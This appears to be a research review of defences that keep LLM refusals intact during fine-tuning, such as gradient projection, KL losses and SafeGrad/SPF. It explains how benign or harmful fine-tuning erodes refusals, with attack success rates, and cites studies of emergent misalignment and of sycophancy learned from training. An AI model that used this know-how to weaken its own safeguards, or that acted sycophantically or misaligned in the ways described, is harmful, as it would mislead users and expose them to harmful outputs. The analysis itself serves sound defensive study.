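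The theorem also assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts a multiple of the gradient. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments with AdamW, which scales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. This rescaling can undo the projection. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 1) and the projected task gradient is (−1, 1), so their inner product is zero. If AdamW divides the second entry by four, the step follows (−1, 0.25) instead. Its inner product with the safety gradient is −0.75, so the safety loss rises by 0.75η.

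AdamW also averages each gradient with earlier ones. With the settings Zhang and colleagues report, half the weight in that average goes to earlier steps, whose projections used older safety gradients. A developer could avoid both problems by projecting the finished AdamW update instead of the gradient. Yi and colleagues also use AdamW, but SafeGrad's added safety gradient gives it some margin for error.

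Each task gradient is noisy because it comes from a small batch of data. Zhang and colleagues give a second limit, for the total rise over a run, which depends on how far the task loss falls and on the amount of noise. This limit appears to be too low. It depends on the squared length of the batch gradients used in training, but the preceding step in the proof bounds only the gradient over all the data, which can be much shorter. Correcting this adds a term of up to βη²*N*σ² / 2, where *N* is the number of steps and σ² is the variance of the noise. In the worked case, the missing term would be close to 0.5 if nearly all of the gradient's squared length were noise. The limit for a single step does not have this flaw.

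SafeGrad projects against the gradient of one batch from the protected set at a time, so a step that leaves that batch's loss unchanged can still raise the average loss over the whole set. SPF's safety gradient has no sampling noise because SPF always uses the same safety example.

Finally, the smoothness constant has to hold throughout training, but there is some evidence that curvature increases as training proceeds. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the *sharpness* of refusals in each block of weights, which is roughly how strongly a small change in the most sensitive direction affects the probability of refusing. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, sharpness had fallen in the middle layers but increased by a factor of 11.2 in one of the last layer's weight matrices. Sharpness for a general-knowledge task increased by a factor of only about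 1.2 in the same matrix. If the smoothness constant in the worked case rose by the same factor as refusal sharpness, from 10 to 112, the limit over 1,000 steps would rise from 0.5 to 5.6, which is too high to be useful.

That calculation is only a rough guide, because sharpness in one matrix differs from the smoothness of the whole loss. Guo and colleagues think the increase partly explains why refusals fail, but it could also be a result of the failure. They compute sharpness from the gradients of the refusals' log-probabilities, which are tiny when the model is almost certain to refuse and grow as it becomes less certain.

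### Can curvature defeat projection?

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, make a much stronger claim about curvature. They argue that first-order defences, including projections, give false reassurance because the path of training curves towards the weights that safety depends on. Their argument depends on three conditions. First, a few directions in weight space strongly affect safety. Second, the fine-tuning gradient starts almost at right angles to those directions, so early steps look safe. Third, the gradient turns towards those directions as the weights change.

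Under these conditions, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time. The safety loss grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training time would multiply the increase in safety loss by 16.

Fine-tuning can raise the safety loss even if it starts in a direction that leaves that loss unchanged. Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, which both start at zero. The safety loss is 5*x*², so only *x* matters for refusals, and the task loss is −*y* − *xy*. At the start, the task gradient is (0, −1), so training increases *y* and leaves *x* alone. Once *y* is above zero, the first entry of the gradient is −*y*, so training increases *x* too. After a training time τ (the number of steps times the step size), *x* is about τ²/2 and the safety loss is about 1.25τ⁴. Doubling τ from 0.1 to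 0.2 therefore raises the safety loss about 16-fold, from 0.000125 to 0.002.

However, neither this example nor the training in Springer and colleagues' theorem uses gradient projection. If a developer removed the first entry of the task gradient at every step, *x* would never move. A method that recalculates the safety gradient at each step, as A-GEM does, would also stop the drift almost immediately. With a step size of 0.01, *x* would reach 0.0001 on the second step. On the third, the two gradients would conflict, and projection would hold *x* there. Springer and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that drift is inevitable "unless projections are continuously updated". SafeGrad and SPF update their projections at every step.

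The argument is stronger against a projection that stays fixed while the sensitive directions change. Sun and colleagues tested this by varying how often they refreshed their protected directions. Factual accuracy on SimpleQA was 3.35 when they refreshed every 5 steps, 2.91 when they refreshed every 10, and 1.50 when they never refreshed, which was no better than the 1.57 without any projection. However, the model with the fixed projection scored highest of all on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

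Curvature also remains a problem for requests that nobody measured. Suppose we add a third weight *z* to the example, make refusals to unmeasured requests depend on it, and add −*zy* to the task loss. Even with *x* held steady, *z* drifts upwards just as *x* did without protection. The safety loss would not show this drift, even if a developer refreshed the projection at every step.

The proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. It sets a lower limit on the damage by subtracting an error term that grows with the third power of time from a term that grows with the fourth power. Early in training, when the law is supposed to hold, the third power is larger, so the lower limit can be negative, which doesn't guarantee any damage. The two-weight example avoids this problem only because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. In a real network, the region where the model is safe might curve in the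 same direction as the training path, in which case the drift would do less harm.

Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets. Another model graded their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. They found that safety depends mostly on a few directions, in line with the first condition. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights along those directions, which they called an overlap score. When they trained all the weights, this score mostly separated the datasets that did serious damage from those that did little. But it did not distinguish a set of 100 everyday instructions that other researchers had picked for their tendency to break safety, even though training on them raised the Llama model's harm grade from 1.11 to 3.70.

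With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones frozen, there was no clear relationship between overlap and harm. Yi and colleagues use LoRA for SafeGrad, so the theory has the least support in the setting used for one of the main protection methods. Springer and colleagues did not measure the turning of the gradient, which they say would take too much computation, and they did not test a projection method. It is also hard to call the damage inevitable, because in their own results the Llama model's harm grade after LoRA fine-tuning on dialogue summaries or on mathematics was 1.10, slightly lower than before.

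### Does harmless data conflict with refusals?

SafeGrad and SPF use projection only when they detect a conflict, and researchers disagree about how often benign data causes one. Yi and colleagues report cosine similarities of 0.02 on benign data and −0.16 on wholly harmful data, and conclude that benign data does not conflict with safety. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does. They describe their values for mathematics and code as mostly negative, but also as oscillating around zero, which is a weaker claim.

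Several differences could explain the disagreement. Yi and colleagues' standard task is labelling the sentiment of film reviews, which has very short answers, while solutions to mathematics problems and database queries are longer and more varied. Their safety data covers many kinds of harmful request, whereas SPF uses a single question and answer. They also train only LoRA weights. Finally, they report one figure for each mix of data, whereas Zhang and colleagues track the similarity step by step. Measuring both safety losses on the same model and mathematics data would help show which of these differences matter.

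A projection that acts only on conflicts stops fine-tuning steps from raising the safety loss but still lets them lower it. Suppose the inner product of the two gradients alternates between +0.05 and −0.05 over 1,000 steps of size 0.01. With plain fine-tuning, the rises and falls in the safety loss cancel out. With projection, the 500 steps that would have raised the loss leave it unchanged, and the other 500 lower it by 0.25 in total. Zhang and colleagues use this effect to explain why the attack success rate fell during their protected runs. If the inner product were always slightly positive, as a literal reading of Yi and colleagues' figure suggests, SPF would do nothing and the safety loss would fall anyway.

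Guo and colleagues doubt that gradient conflict is the main cause of the damage. They fine-tuned models on benign examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, on examples with little conflict, and on a random selection. All three sets broke safety to a similar degree. Across their experiments, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests answered up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 benign examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict with particular examples is enough to cause a collapse but not necessary for one.

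This is good evidence that the gradients of individual examples before training don't reliably predict damage, but weaker evidence against conflict during training. If the steps are small, a loss can rise over a run only if its gradient conflicts with the update at some point, so examples that conflicted little at the start may have conflicted more later. Alternatively, large steps could have raised the loss through curvature. The refusals may also have failed on requests that the measured loss did not cover, in which case a projection based on that loss might never have changed an update.

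### From likelihood to answers

A low safety loss does guarantee something about behaviour on the protected prompts. If the loss on a single prompt is 0.105, a model that samples in proportion to its probabilities gives the target refusal 90% of the time. An average loss of 0.105 over 100 prompts is a looser guarantee. At most 15 of the target refusals can have a probability below one half, because each of those adds at least 0.69 to the total loss of 10.5. A KL loss gives a similar guarantee that covers refusals in any wording. If the divergence over whole answers to a prompt is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality implies that the chance of refusing that prompt can have changed by at most 10 percentage points.

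Losses on other kinds of text can be harder to interpret. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on harmful text, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on everyday instructions barely changed the average loss, from 8.54 to 8.09. Across three models, the losses on individual examples before and after fine-tuning were also closely correlated (0.85 to 0.99). Bach and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning leaves a model's safety mechanisms largely in place, even though the model's behaviour becomes less safe.

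The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would be perfect even if every loss had fallen by the same large amount. A small change in average loss can also mean a large change in likelihood. If 8.54 and 8.09 are averages per token, a typical 20-token passage became about 8,000 times as likely, though it was so unlikely to begin with that it might still never appear in an answer.

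Bach and colleagues also report that the shape of the loss surface for harmful text changed by only 1.46%, while Guo and colleagues found an 11-fold rise in sharpness. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Bach and colleagues' measure of shape is also based on a correlation and would not change if the surface became uniformly steeper. The two groups also measured different losses: Bach and colleagues used harmful text, and Guo and colleagues used refusals.

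A small change in likelihood can matter most at the start of an answer. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal with probability 0.52, and with agreement otherwise. If it always picks the likelier option, it refuses every time. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusal to 0.47, it complies every time. The loss on that opening rises by only 0.10, which would add 0.001 to an average over 100 prompts.

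Guo and colleagues observed a shift of this kind inside a model. At each layer, they compared the scores of words that typically begin a refusal with those of words that begin a compliant answer. In the safety-trained model, the refusal words scored higher by the final layers. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, their scores still rose through the layers, but the scores of the compliance words rose earlier and stayed higher. In the same study, a fixed refusal-style opening cut the attack success rate by 50% without any change to the weights, so the model evidently still had much of what it needed to refuse.

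Even when a model almost always refuses a request, a small drop in its probability of refusal can matter, because a user can ask more than once. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.99, answers it harmfully otherwise, and samples each reply independently. A user who asks ten times has about a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer. If the probability of refusal falls to 0.97, the loss rises by only 0.02, but the user's chance rises to about 26%.

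## Does protection carry over to harmful requests outside the protected set?

The first-order formula relates carry-over to the similarity between gradients. Researchers can also measure carry-over directly by fine-tuning a model with protection, sending it harmful requests from outside the protected set and having a judge count the harmful answers. SafeGrad and SPF both did well in their own papers' tests, but SafeGrad's test requests were much closer to its protected examples than SPF's were to its own.

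### New requests from a familiar source

In SafeGrad's main experiment, Yi and colleagues played the part of a customer who uploads 1,000 examples. Most were film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, and between 5% and 25% were harmful requests with compliant answers. This share is the *harmful ratio*. The model was Gemma-3-4B-IT, a chat model from Google with 4 billion parameters, and each defence that needed safety examples had the same number, 100. After fine-tuning, the model answered 1,000 harmful test prompts. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged as unsafe:

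| Harmful ratio | Plain fine-tuning | SafeInstr | Lisa | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 36.5 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 43.3 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Average | 49.36 | 22.84 | 32.84 | 4.02 |

SafeGrad was almost as accurate as plain fine-tuning on the film reviews (93.7% on average, against 94.3%). Its average harmful score was also below 4 when the customer's task was sorting news stories or solving mathematics problems. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct the average was 2.92, against 53.06 without protection, and with Qwen2.5-7B it was 5.78, against 45.52.

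SafeInstr, which mixes the safety examples into the customer's data, did as well as SafeGrad at a harmful ratio of 5%, where its 100 safety examples outnumbered the 50 harmful ones. It failed at 25%, where there were 250 harmful examples. SafeGrad applies the safety gradient at every step with a fixed weight, whatever the customer uploads. The gap between the two methods is therefore probably due more to how strongly each applies its safety examples than to how well the examples generalise. Under either method, the safety examples protected against new prompts when they had enough influence.

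The test prompts, the protected examples and the harmful training examples all come from BeaverTails. The test prompts are new requests, but they probably resemble the protected ones in topic and style. The harmful training examples also resemble the protected set, which should help the defence, because the safety gradient is then more likely to point directly against the gradient of the harmful examples.

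Results from a related defence suggest that protection depends on how closely the safety examples match the attack. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes an ordinary step on the customer's data and then checks the safety loss. If the loss exceeds a threshold, it moves the weights back along the safety gradient, with a cap on the size of the correction. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematics problems with 10% harmful BeaverTails examples added, and varied how closely the safety examples resembled this training data. The attack success rate was 68.8% with dissimilar safety examples, 11.4% with fairly similar ones and 16.6% with very similar ones. They attribute the rise at very high similarity to the safety examples covering too narrow a range of harms.

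They describe this as an effect of relevance to the customer's task. But they scored each safety example by its similarity to the nearest training example, and the nearest neighbour of a harmful request is more likely to be another harmful request than a mathematics problem. If so, their result means that protection works best when the defender's safety examples resemble the attacker's training examples. A provider that inspects the uploaded data can choose its safety examples accordingly, but if it uses one fixed set, protection depends on how closely that set happens to match the data.

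### A re-test with other sources

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, ran SafeGrad again as a comparison for a defence of their own, and they tested it on requests from other sources. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with 10% harmful BeaverTails examples. The test prompts came from BeaverTails and from two unrelated public benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The harmful score is again the percentage of unsafe answers, but according to the classifier that the creators of BeaverTails proposed:

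| Method | BeaverTails | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 27.60 | 28.75 | 30.91 |
| SPARD | 20.60 | 30.00 | 27.73 |
| SafeGrad | 18.50 | 23.50 | 23.64 |
| Lisa | 14.80 | 20.75 | 22.73 |
| Surgery | 8.90 | 9.50 | 12.95 |

SafeGrad cut the score by 33% on BeaverTails, 18% on HarmBench and 24% on SORRY-Bench. SPARD cut it by a quarter on BeaverTails and did not help on HarmBench. Protection therefore seems to weaken, but not always disappear, on requests from outside the familiar source, though the differences are too small to be sure. The percentages for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are consistent with test sets of about 400 prompts, so SafeGrad's five-point gain on HarmBench could be partly luck. Liu and colleagues' comparison also lacks the original model's scores, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning caused all of the unsafe answers.

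Surgery itself cut the score by 58% to 68% on all three sets. Its safety examples also come from a version of BeaverTails, so examples from a single source can protect against harmful requests from other sources. Surgery uses a penalty instead of gradient projection. The penalty applies when the network's attention heads, which pass information between tokens, concentrate more heavily on one token in harmful answers than in refusals. These results deserve the same caution as SafeGrad's because they come from the method's own developers.

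Even on BeaverTails, SafeGrad did much worse in Liu and colleagues' tests than in Yi and colleagues'. The customer's task explains little of the gap, because with film reviews Liu and colleagues still measured 16.10 for SafeGrad and 34.20 for plain fine-tuning. They trained all the weights, whereas Yi and colleagues used LoRA, and they trained for half as many epochs. Their classifier may also be stricter. With no harmful examples in the mathematics data, plain fine-tuning scored 15.10 and SafeGrad 13.10. Making 10% of the data harmful raised the score by 12.5 points for plain fine-tuning and 5.4 for SafeGrad, so SafeGrad prevented a little over half of the increase.

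The results also depend on the model. With Gemma2-9B, SafeGrad scored 9.50 and plain fine-tuning scored 27.30. With Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in these experiments, the scores were 17.30 and 27.30. Lisa beat SafeGrad on the Llama model but scored 32.20 on Gemma, which is worse than plain fine-tuning.

This is the closest thing to a replication of SafeGrad, but it is not fully independent because Tiansheng Huang is an author of both papers (and the first author of Lisa). Researchers also tend to put less work into tuning rival methods than their own. I trust the direction of SafeGrad's effect, which held in all of these comparisons, much more than the score of 4.

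### From one example to many kinds of harm

SPF faces a harder test, because its one protected question, about bypassing safety checks, names no particular harm. Zhang and colleagues tested it on HEx-PHI, the set of harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' work, which covers categories such as malware, fraud and physical harm. A classifier from HarmBench judged the answers. The table gives attack success rates after five epochs of fine-tuning:

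| Fine-tuning data | Model | Original | Unprotected | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| | Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Database queries | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
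| | Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 21.8% | 1.5% |

With SPF, all three models ended harmful fine-tuning within half a percentage point of where they started. GPT-4's grades showed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, the Llama model averaged 1.06 at the start, 4.82 after unprotected fine-tuning and 1.09 after fine-tuning with SPF. In a separate comparison on mixed mathematics and harmful data, the attack success rate was 0% with SPF, 29.4% with 1,000 safety examples mixed in, and 12.6% with Lisa, using 500 examples.

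This is much better evidence of carry-over than a test within BeaverTails. The harmful training examples come from the same research group as the test instructions, but that should favour the attack rather than the defence. The recovery is also surprisingly complete, because SPF removes only about ten directions from each block of weights, and 100 harmful examples could in principle teach a model to comply through the thousands that remain. Another group should replicate a result this strong, but no replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

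Zhang and colleagues also varied the protected example. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and harmful data and measured attack success separately for each category of harm. Some runs used an example from one category, such as a question about counterfeiting money with a refusal that mentions counterfeiting. Others used one of three generic examples, such as "How can I cause damage?", or averaged the gradient over 64 examples from several categories. The researchers checked that none of these prompts appeared in HEx-PHI.

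An example from one harm category brought attack success close to zero within that category in most cases, but the protection did not always carry over fully to other categories. Each generic example worked across all categories and did about as well as the batch of 64. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different kinds of harm share their main safety directions, and that one generic example is enough to find them.

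The failures of the category examples complicate that conclusion. If the main directions were the same for every kind of harm, we should be able to find them as well with a question about counterfeiting as with a generic one. It seems more likely that each refusal has a shared part and a topic-specific part, and that a generic example contains mostly the shared part. The wording of the answers may also matter, since the category refusals discuss their topic and the generic ones mostly don't. The experiment changed the question and the answer together, but pairing the counterfeiting question with a plain "I can't help with that" would separate the two effects.

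### Why attack success can fall below the original model's

After protected fine-tuning on mathematics, Mistral's attack success rate fell from its original 23.6% to 1.8%. SPF therefore did more than prevent damage, although it never adds a safety gradient to the update. Zhang and colleagues explain that SPF corrects only the steps that would weaken refusals and keeps those that strengthen them.

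The pattern in the table fits this explanation. The gradient of harmful data conflicts strongly with the safety gradient, so SPF has few helpful steps to keep, and attack success ends near its original value. Mathematics and database queries provide many more helpful steps, some of which help only because of which training examples happened to be drawn. By keeping these steps, SPF in effect does safety training with the customer's own data.

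It follows that the protected loss was probably not steady in these runs but falling. The main results give attack success and graded harm, not the loss on the safety example, so it is hard to say how much of a fall in loss went with how much change in behaviour. The explanation also leaves a gap. It accounts for a better refusal of one question about safety checks, and something else has to connect that question to malware and fraud. (A model that had begun to refuse harmless requests as well would produce the same low rates. Mistral's mathematics accuracy matched that of the unprotected model, which rules out only the crudest form of this.)

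### Do a few directions control refusals?

Zhang and colleagues answer that refusals depend on a small set of directions in the weights, whatever the request. They found that the safety gradient was concentrated in a few directions in the Llama model, and slightly more so in Mistral and Qwen, where the ten strongest directions held 88% and 90% of the gradient's squared size. They also rely on the overlap of more than 0.8 between the directions from one example and those from a full batch.

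Both measurements need a control. Refusals are shorter and more alike than solutions to mathematics problems, and that difference alone could produce the same contrast. Measuring the concentration for a short harmless reply, such as "Sure, happy to help," would test whether it is related to safety.

The overlap expected by chance is the number of directions in the larger set divided by the number of rows in the block. With ten directions on each side and 4,000 rows, chance would give 0.0025, so an overlap of 0.8 would be striking. If the batch had 3,200 directions, chance alone would give 0.8. Zhang and colleagues do not report a chance level.

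In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a separate set of safety directions and concluded that there isn't one. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and took the strongest directions of the difference as candidates. They also fine-tuned the base models on safe answers from BeaverTails and took candidates from the resulting weight changes.

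In their first experiment, they fine-tuned models on either mathematics or harmful data, then kept only the part of the weight change that lay along the candidate directions. The directions mattered for both kinds of training, whereas directions specific to safety should matter only for harmful training. In Llama-2-7B, harmful training raised the average harm grade (from 1 to 5) from 1.74 to 3.41. The grade was 2.34 when they kept the strongest quarter of the candidate directions and 1.91 when they kept a random quarter. Mathematics training raised accuracy from 20% to 30%. Accuracy was 24% with the strongest quarter and 23% with a random quarter.

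Ponkshe and colleagues read this as a sign that the candidates are simply directions in which any training has a large effect. That is reasonable, but the effects on harm and mathematics differ more than their summary suggests. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest quarter reproduced 36% of the added harm, compared with 10% for a random quarter. For mathematics, the figures were 40% and 30%. The directions had a clearer advantage for harm in this model, but for mathematics in Llama-3.2-1B.

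In the second experiment, which is closer to a defence, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the candidate directions from the weight change. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing the strongest candidates lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, and did not reduce harmfulness any faster.

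Their other two experiments compared sets of directions without removing any. The main directions of harmful training overlapped more with those of mathematics training than with those of the developer's original alignment training. In the models' internal activations, two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with mathematics questions. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that projection is unlikely to suppress harmful behaviour without a comparable loss of useful ability.

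This kind of overlap is weaker evidence than the removal experiment because it ignores position and sign. For example, one group of activations could have the form (1, *x*) and another (−1, *x*), with *x* varying in both. The two groups span the same plane, so they overlap completely, but the first number separates them perfectly. This may be why DataShield found clearly separate groups of activations for harmful and harmless prompts in Llama3-8B-Instruct. For weight changes, the measure gives the same value for an update that strengthens refusals and for its exact reverse.

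### What the dispute means for projection

Ponkshe and colleagues' argument is strongest against methods that take a fixed set of directions from earlier weight changes and use them to filter the finished model. SPF refreshes its directions at every step and uses them only when there is a conflict. It also removes far fewer directions than the removal experiment, which removed from 1% to 99% of them. In a block with 4,000 rows, SPF's ten directions are 0.25% of the total.

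The two sets of results can both be right. Projection can work with a direction that isn't exclusive to safety, as long as refusals depend heavily on that direction and the model can learn the customer's task without it. With ten directions removed, SPF's mathematics accuracy on the Llama model was 84.7%, compared with 84.9% for plain fine-tuning, so the model evidently didn't need those directions to learn mathematics. Accuracy dropped when 100 or more directions were removed, as one would expect if safety and general learning share much of the same space. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are a good reason not to fix poor carry-over by removing more and more directions.

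Research on activations has similarly moved from describing refusal with a single direction to describing it with many. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) took the difference between each chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Erasing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found cones of up to five dimensions in every model it tested. A cone here is a set of directions whose positive combinations all produce refusals.

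*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that other researchers have also separated a direction for recognising harm from the direction for refusing. A model can then answer a request that it still represents as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) is the most relevant of these studies for held-out categories. It computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for any two kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to unrelated. Further analysis suggested that all the refusals share a core, and that each category also has its own features, which mainly affect the style of the refusal.

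These are directions in activations, and nobody has shown that gradients in weight space are similar to the same degree. If they were, 11 categories might have gradients of equal length, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between every pair. Projecting the task step against one category's gradient would then leave part of every other category's gradient unprotected. That part would be 87% as long as the full gradient, and the step could still raise the loss through it. Projecting against the average of all 11 gradients, which would have a similarity of 0.74 with each of them, would reduce the unprotected part to 67%. An example whose gradient contained only the component shared by all 11 would do almost as well, with a similarity of 0.71.

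Zhang and colleagues observed roughly this order. Protection carried over less reliably with category examples, and about as well with generic examples as with the batch. Even the best of these choices leaves a large remainder, so the calculation does not explain why attack success rates were near zero in every category. SPF removes more than a projection against one gradient does, which may explain part of the difference. The remainder may also mostly affect how the model words a refusal, so the loss on a particular refusal could rise considerably before the model started to comply.

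## Which losses and examples make protection generalise better?

SPF's results suggest that a few well-chosen examples can protect many kinds of refusal. How well a small set protects also depends on the loss. Yi and colleagues ran SafeGrad with two losses and the same projection. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on film reviews with 10% harmful examples mixed in. With ten protected examples, the harmful score (the percentage of unsafe answers) was 31.5 with a refusal loss and 4.6 with a KL loss. Plain fine-tuning on the same data gave 51.0.

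Adding more examples barely changed the results for the KL loss:

| Protected examples | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy on film reviews | 93.8% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 93.7% |

With 1,000 test prompts, a one-point difference between these harmful scores could easily be chance. Yi and colleagues report that the refusal loss needed at least 100 examples to become about as safe as the KL loss. A gap reappeared when more of the customer's data was harmful. At a harmful ratio of 20%, with 100 protected examples, the harmful score was 11.7 with the refusal loss and 4.4 with the KL loss. Task accuracy was almost the same.

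### Why a KL loss may constrain more

Yi and colleagues argue that a refusal loss gives a sparse signal because it depends only on the probabilities of the target tokens. The original model's full distribution also records which other tokens are safe, and by what margin. An invented example for the first token of an answer shows the difference:

| First token | Original model | After fine-tuning |
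|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I can't help") | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Sorry" | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| All others | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If the target refusal starts with "I", the refusal loss on this token is 0.51 both before and after, even though the chance of opening with one of the two refusal words falls from 0.90 to 0.65. The KL loss rises from zero to 0.50 because it compares every row of the table.

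Both losses still give SafeGrad only one gradient per step, so the KL loss does not make any single projection broader. Its advantage probably builds up over many steps. Near the original weights, the KL loss is approximately

L_KL ≈ ½ *d*ᵀ*Fd*,

where *d* is the total change in the weights since the start, and *F*, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the output probabilities on the protected prompts respond to such changes. The gradient is about *Fd*. It grows as the outputs drift, and a small step against it moves them back towards the original. This works for any drift that changes the outputs on the protected prompts, whether or not it affects the target refusal.

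A refusal loss does not depend on the starting weights. It trains the model towards particular refusals, which may be worded differently from the model's usual ones, so some of the training may only change its wording. With ten examples, the model can also memorise the refusals. SafeGrad's run had about 1,000 steps, so if its safety batches held ten examples, like its task batches, the model saw each refusal about 1,000 times. Once the model is nearly certain to give those refusals, the loss and its gradient almost vanish, so adding the safety gradient has very little effect.

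The comparison doesn't separate these explanations. A useful control would be a refusal loss whose targets are the original model's own refusals. If this control closed most of the gap, the wording of the targets would matter more than the rest of the distribution.

### Protecting alignment while teaching bad medical advice

Fine-tuning can damage behaviours other than refusal. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer can teach a model something useful without spreading an unwanted side effect to other contexts. They limited themselves to a set of alignment examples less than a quarter the size of the training data, which did not cover all the contexts where the side effect appeared. Protecting refusals with a short list of prompts is the same problem for a narrower behaviour.

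They compared seven ways of using the examples:

- mixing them into the training data, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty on them
- a penalty on changes to the model's internal activations on them
- gradient projection
- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a form of preference training
- Safe LoRA, which projects the weight changes onto a subspace derived from the difference between a base model and its chat version
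- O-LoRA, which keeps the added weights for the task and for alignment in separate, orthogonal subspaces

Their first experiment used harmful medical advice. Training on it causes *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated questions. The researchers wanted Qwen3-8B to learn to give bad medical advice but remain aligned everywhere else. The bad advice stood in for any behaviour that is valuable in one setting and harmful if it spreads. GPT-4.1-nano scored answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any score below 80 as misaligned because the original model never scored that low.

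The protected examples were about 300 HHH answers, meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Mixing them into the medical data did not help, and general alignment fell slightly. Giving them more weight improved general alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods, and O-LoRA did so poorly that the researchers left it out of their plots.

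Results varied little between runs. Azarbal and colleagues also note that another group, working independently on the same medical data, found a KL penalty more effective than mixing. The ranking of those two methods on this data therefore seems fairly secure. DPO's success is harder to compare with that of the other methods because DPO needs a bad answer to each prompt as well as a good one, although the researchers kept the total number of samples the same.

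### Learning arithmetic without learning to agree

The second experiment began with harmless data. Azarbal and colleagues trained a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answers were always correct, so none of the examples called for the model to disagree.

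Training improved the model's arithmetic, including on remainder problems, which did not appear explicitly in the data. It also made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it confirmed false statements even when it answered a plain question correctly. The sycophancy was strongest in mathematics but also appeared on questions about capital cities and medical advice. The protected examples were conversations in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake about a capital city.

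Gradient projection gave the best combination of arithmetic and resistance to sycophancy. The KL penalty and the penalty on internal activations were also promising. But with six training runs per method, the confidence intervals were wide, and results varied a lot even for ordinary training without protection, so this experiment doesn't establish that projection beats a KL penalty.

Unlike SafeGrad, this method projects the task gradient at every step, even when the task and alignment gradients agree, and never adds the alignment gradient to the update. To first order, and before the optimiser rescales the step, the loss on the alignment examples therefore stays constant. This makes the method a closer test than SafeGrad of what a steady loss achieves by itself.

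Projection was not among the two best methods in the medical experiment. One possible reason is that, under the first-order condition, protection depends on how similar the gradients are. Confirming a wrong divisor and correcting a wrong capital are opposite responses to the same kind of conversation, so their gradients may conflict strongly. The HHH answers probably have less in common with what changes when a model learns to give bad medical advice. Azarbal and colleagues did not report the gradient similarities needed to check this explanation.

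### Overfitting the proxy

Azarbal and colleagues call the failure of mixing a form of *Goodharting*, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. They mean that the model learns to do well on the alignment examples without keeping the general behaviour they represent.

They found that protection depended on how close the examples were in meaning to the behaviour at risk. In the sycophancy setting, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about that subject. They call their evidence for this anecdotal, but if it holds up, a developer needs to know in advance which behaviour is likely to fail. SPF's generic refusal, however, protected across categories of harm, perhaps because refusals to different requests have more in common than corrections about different subjects do.

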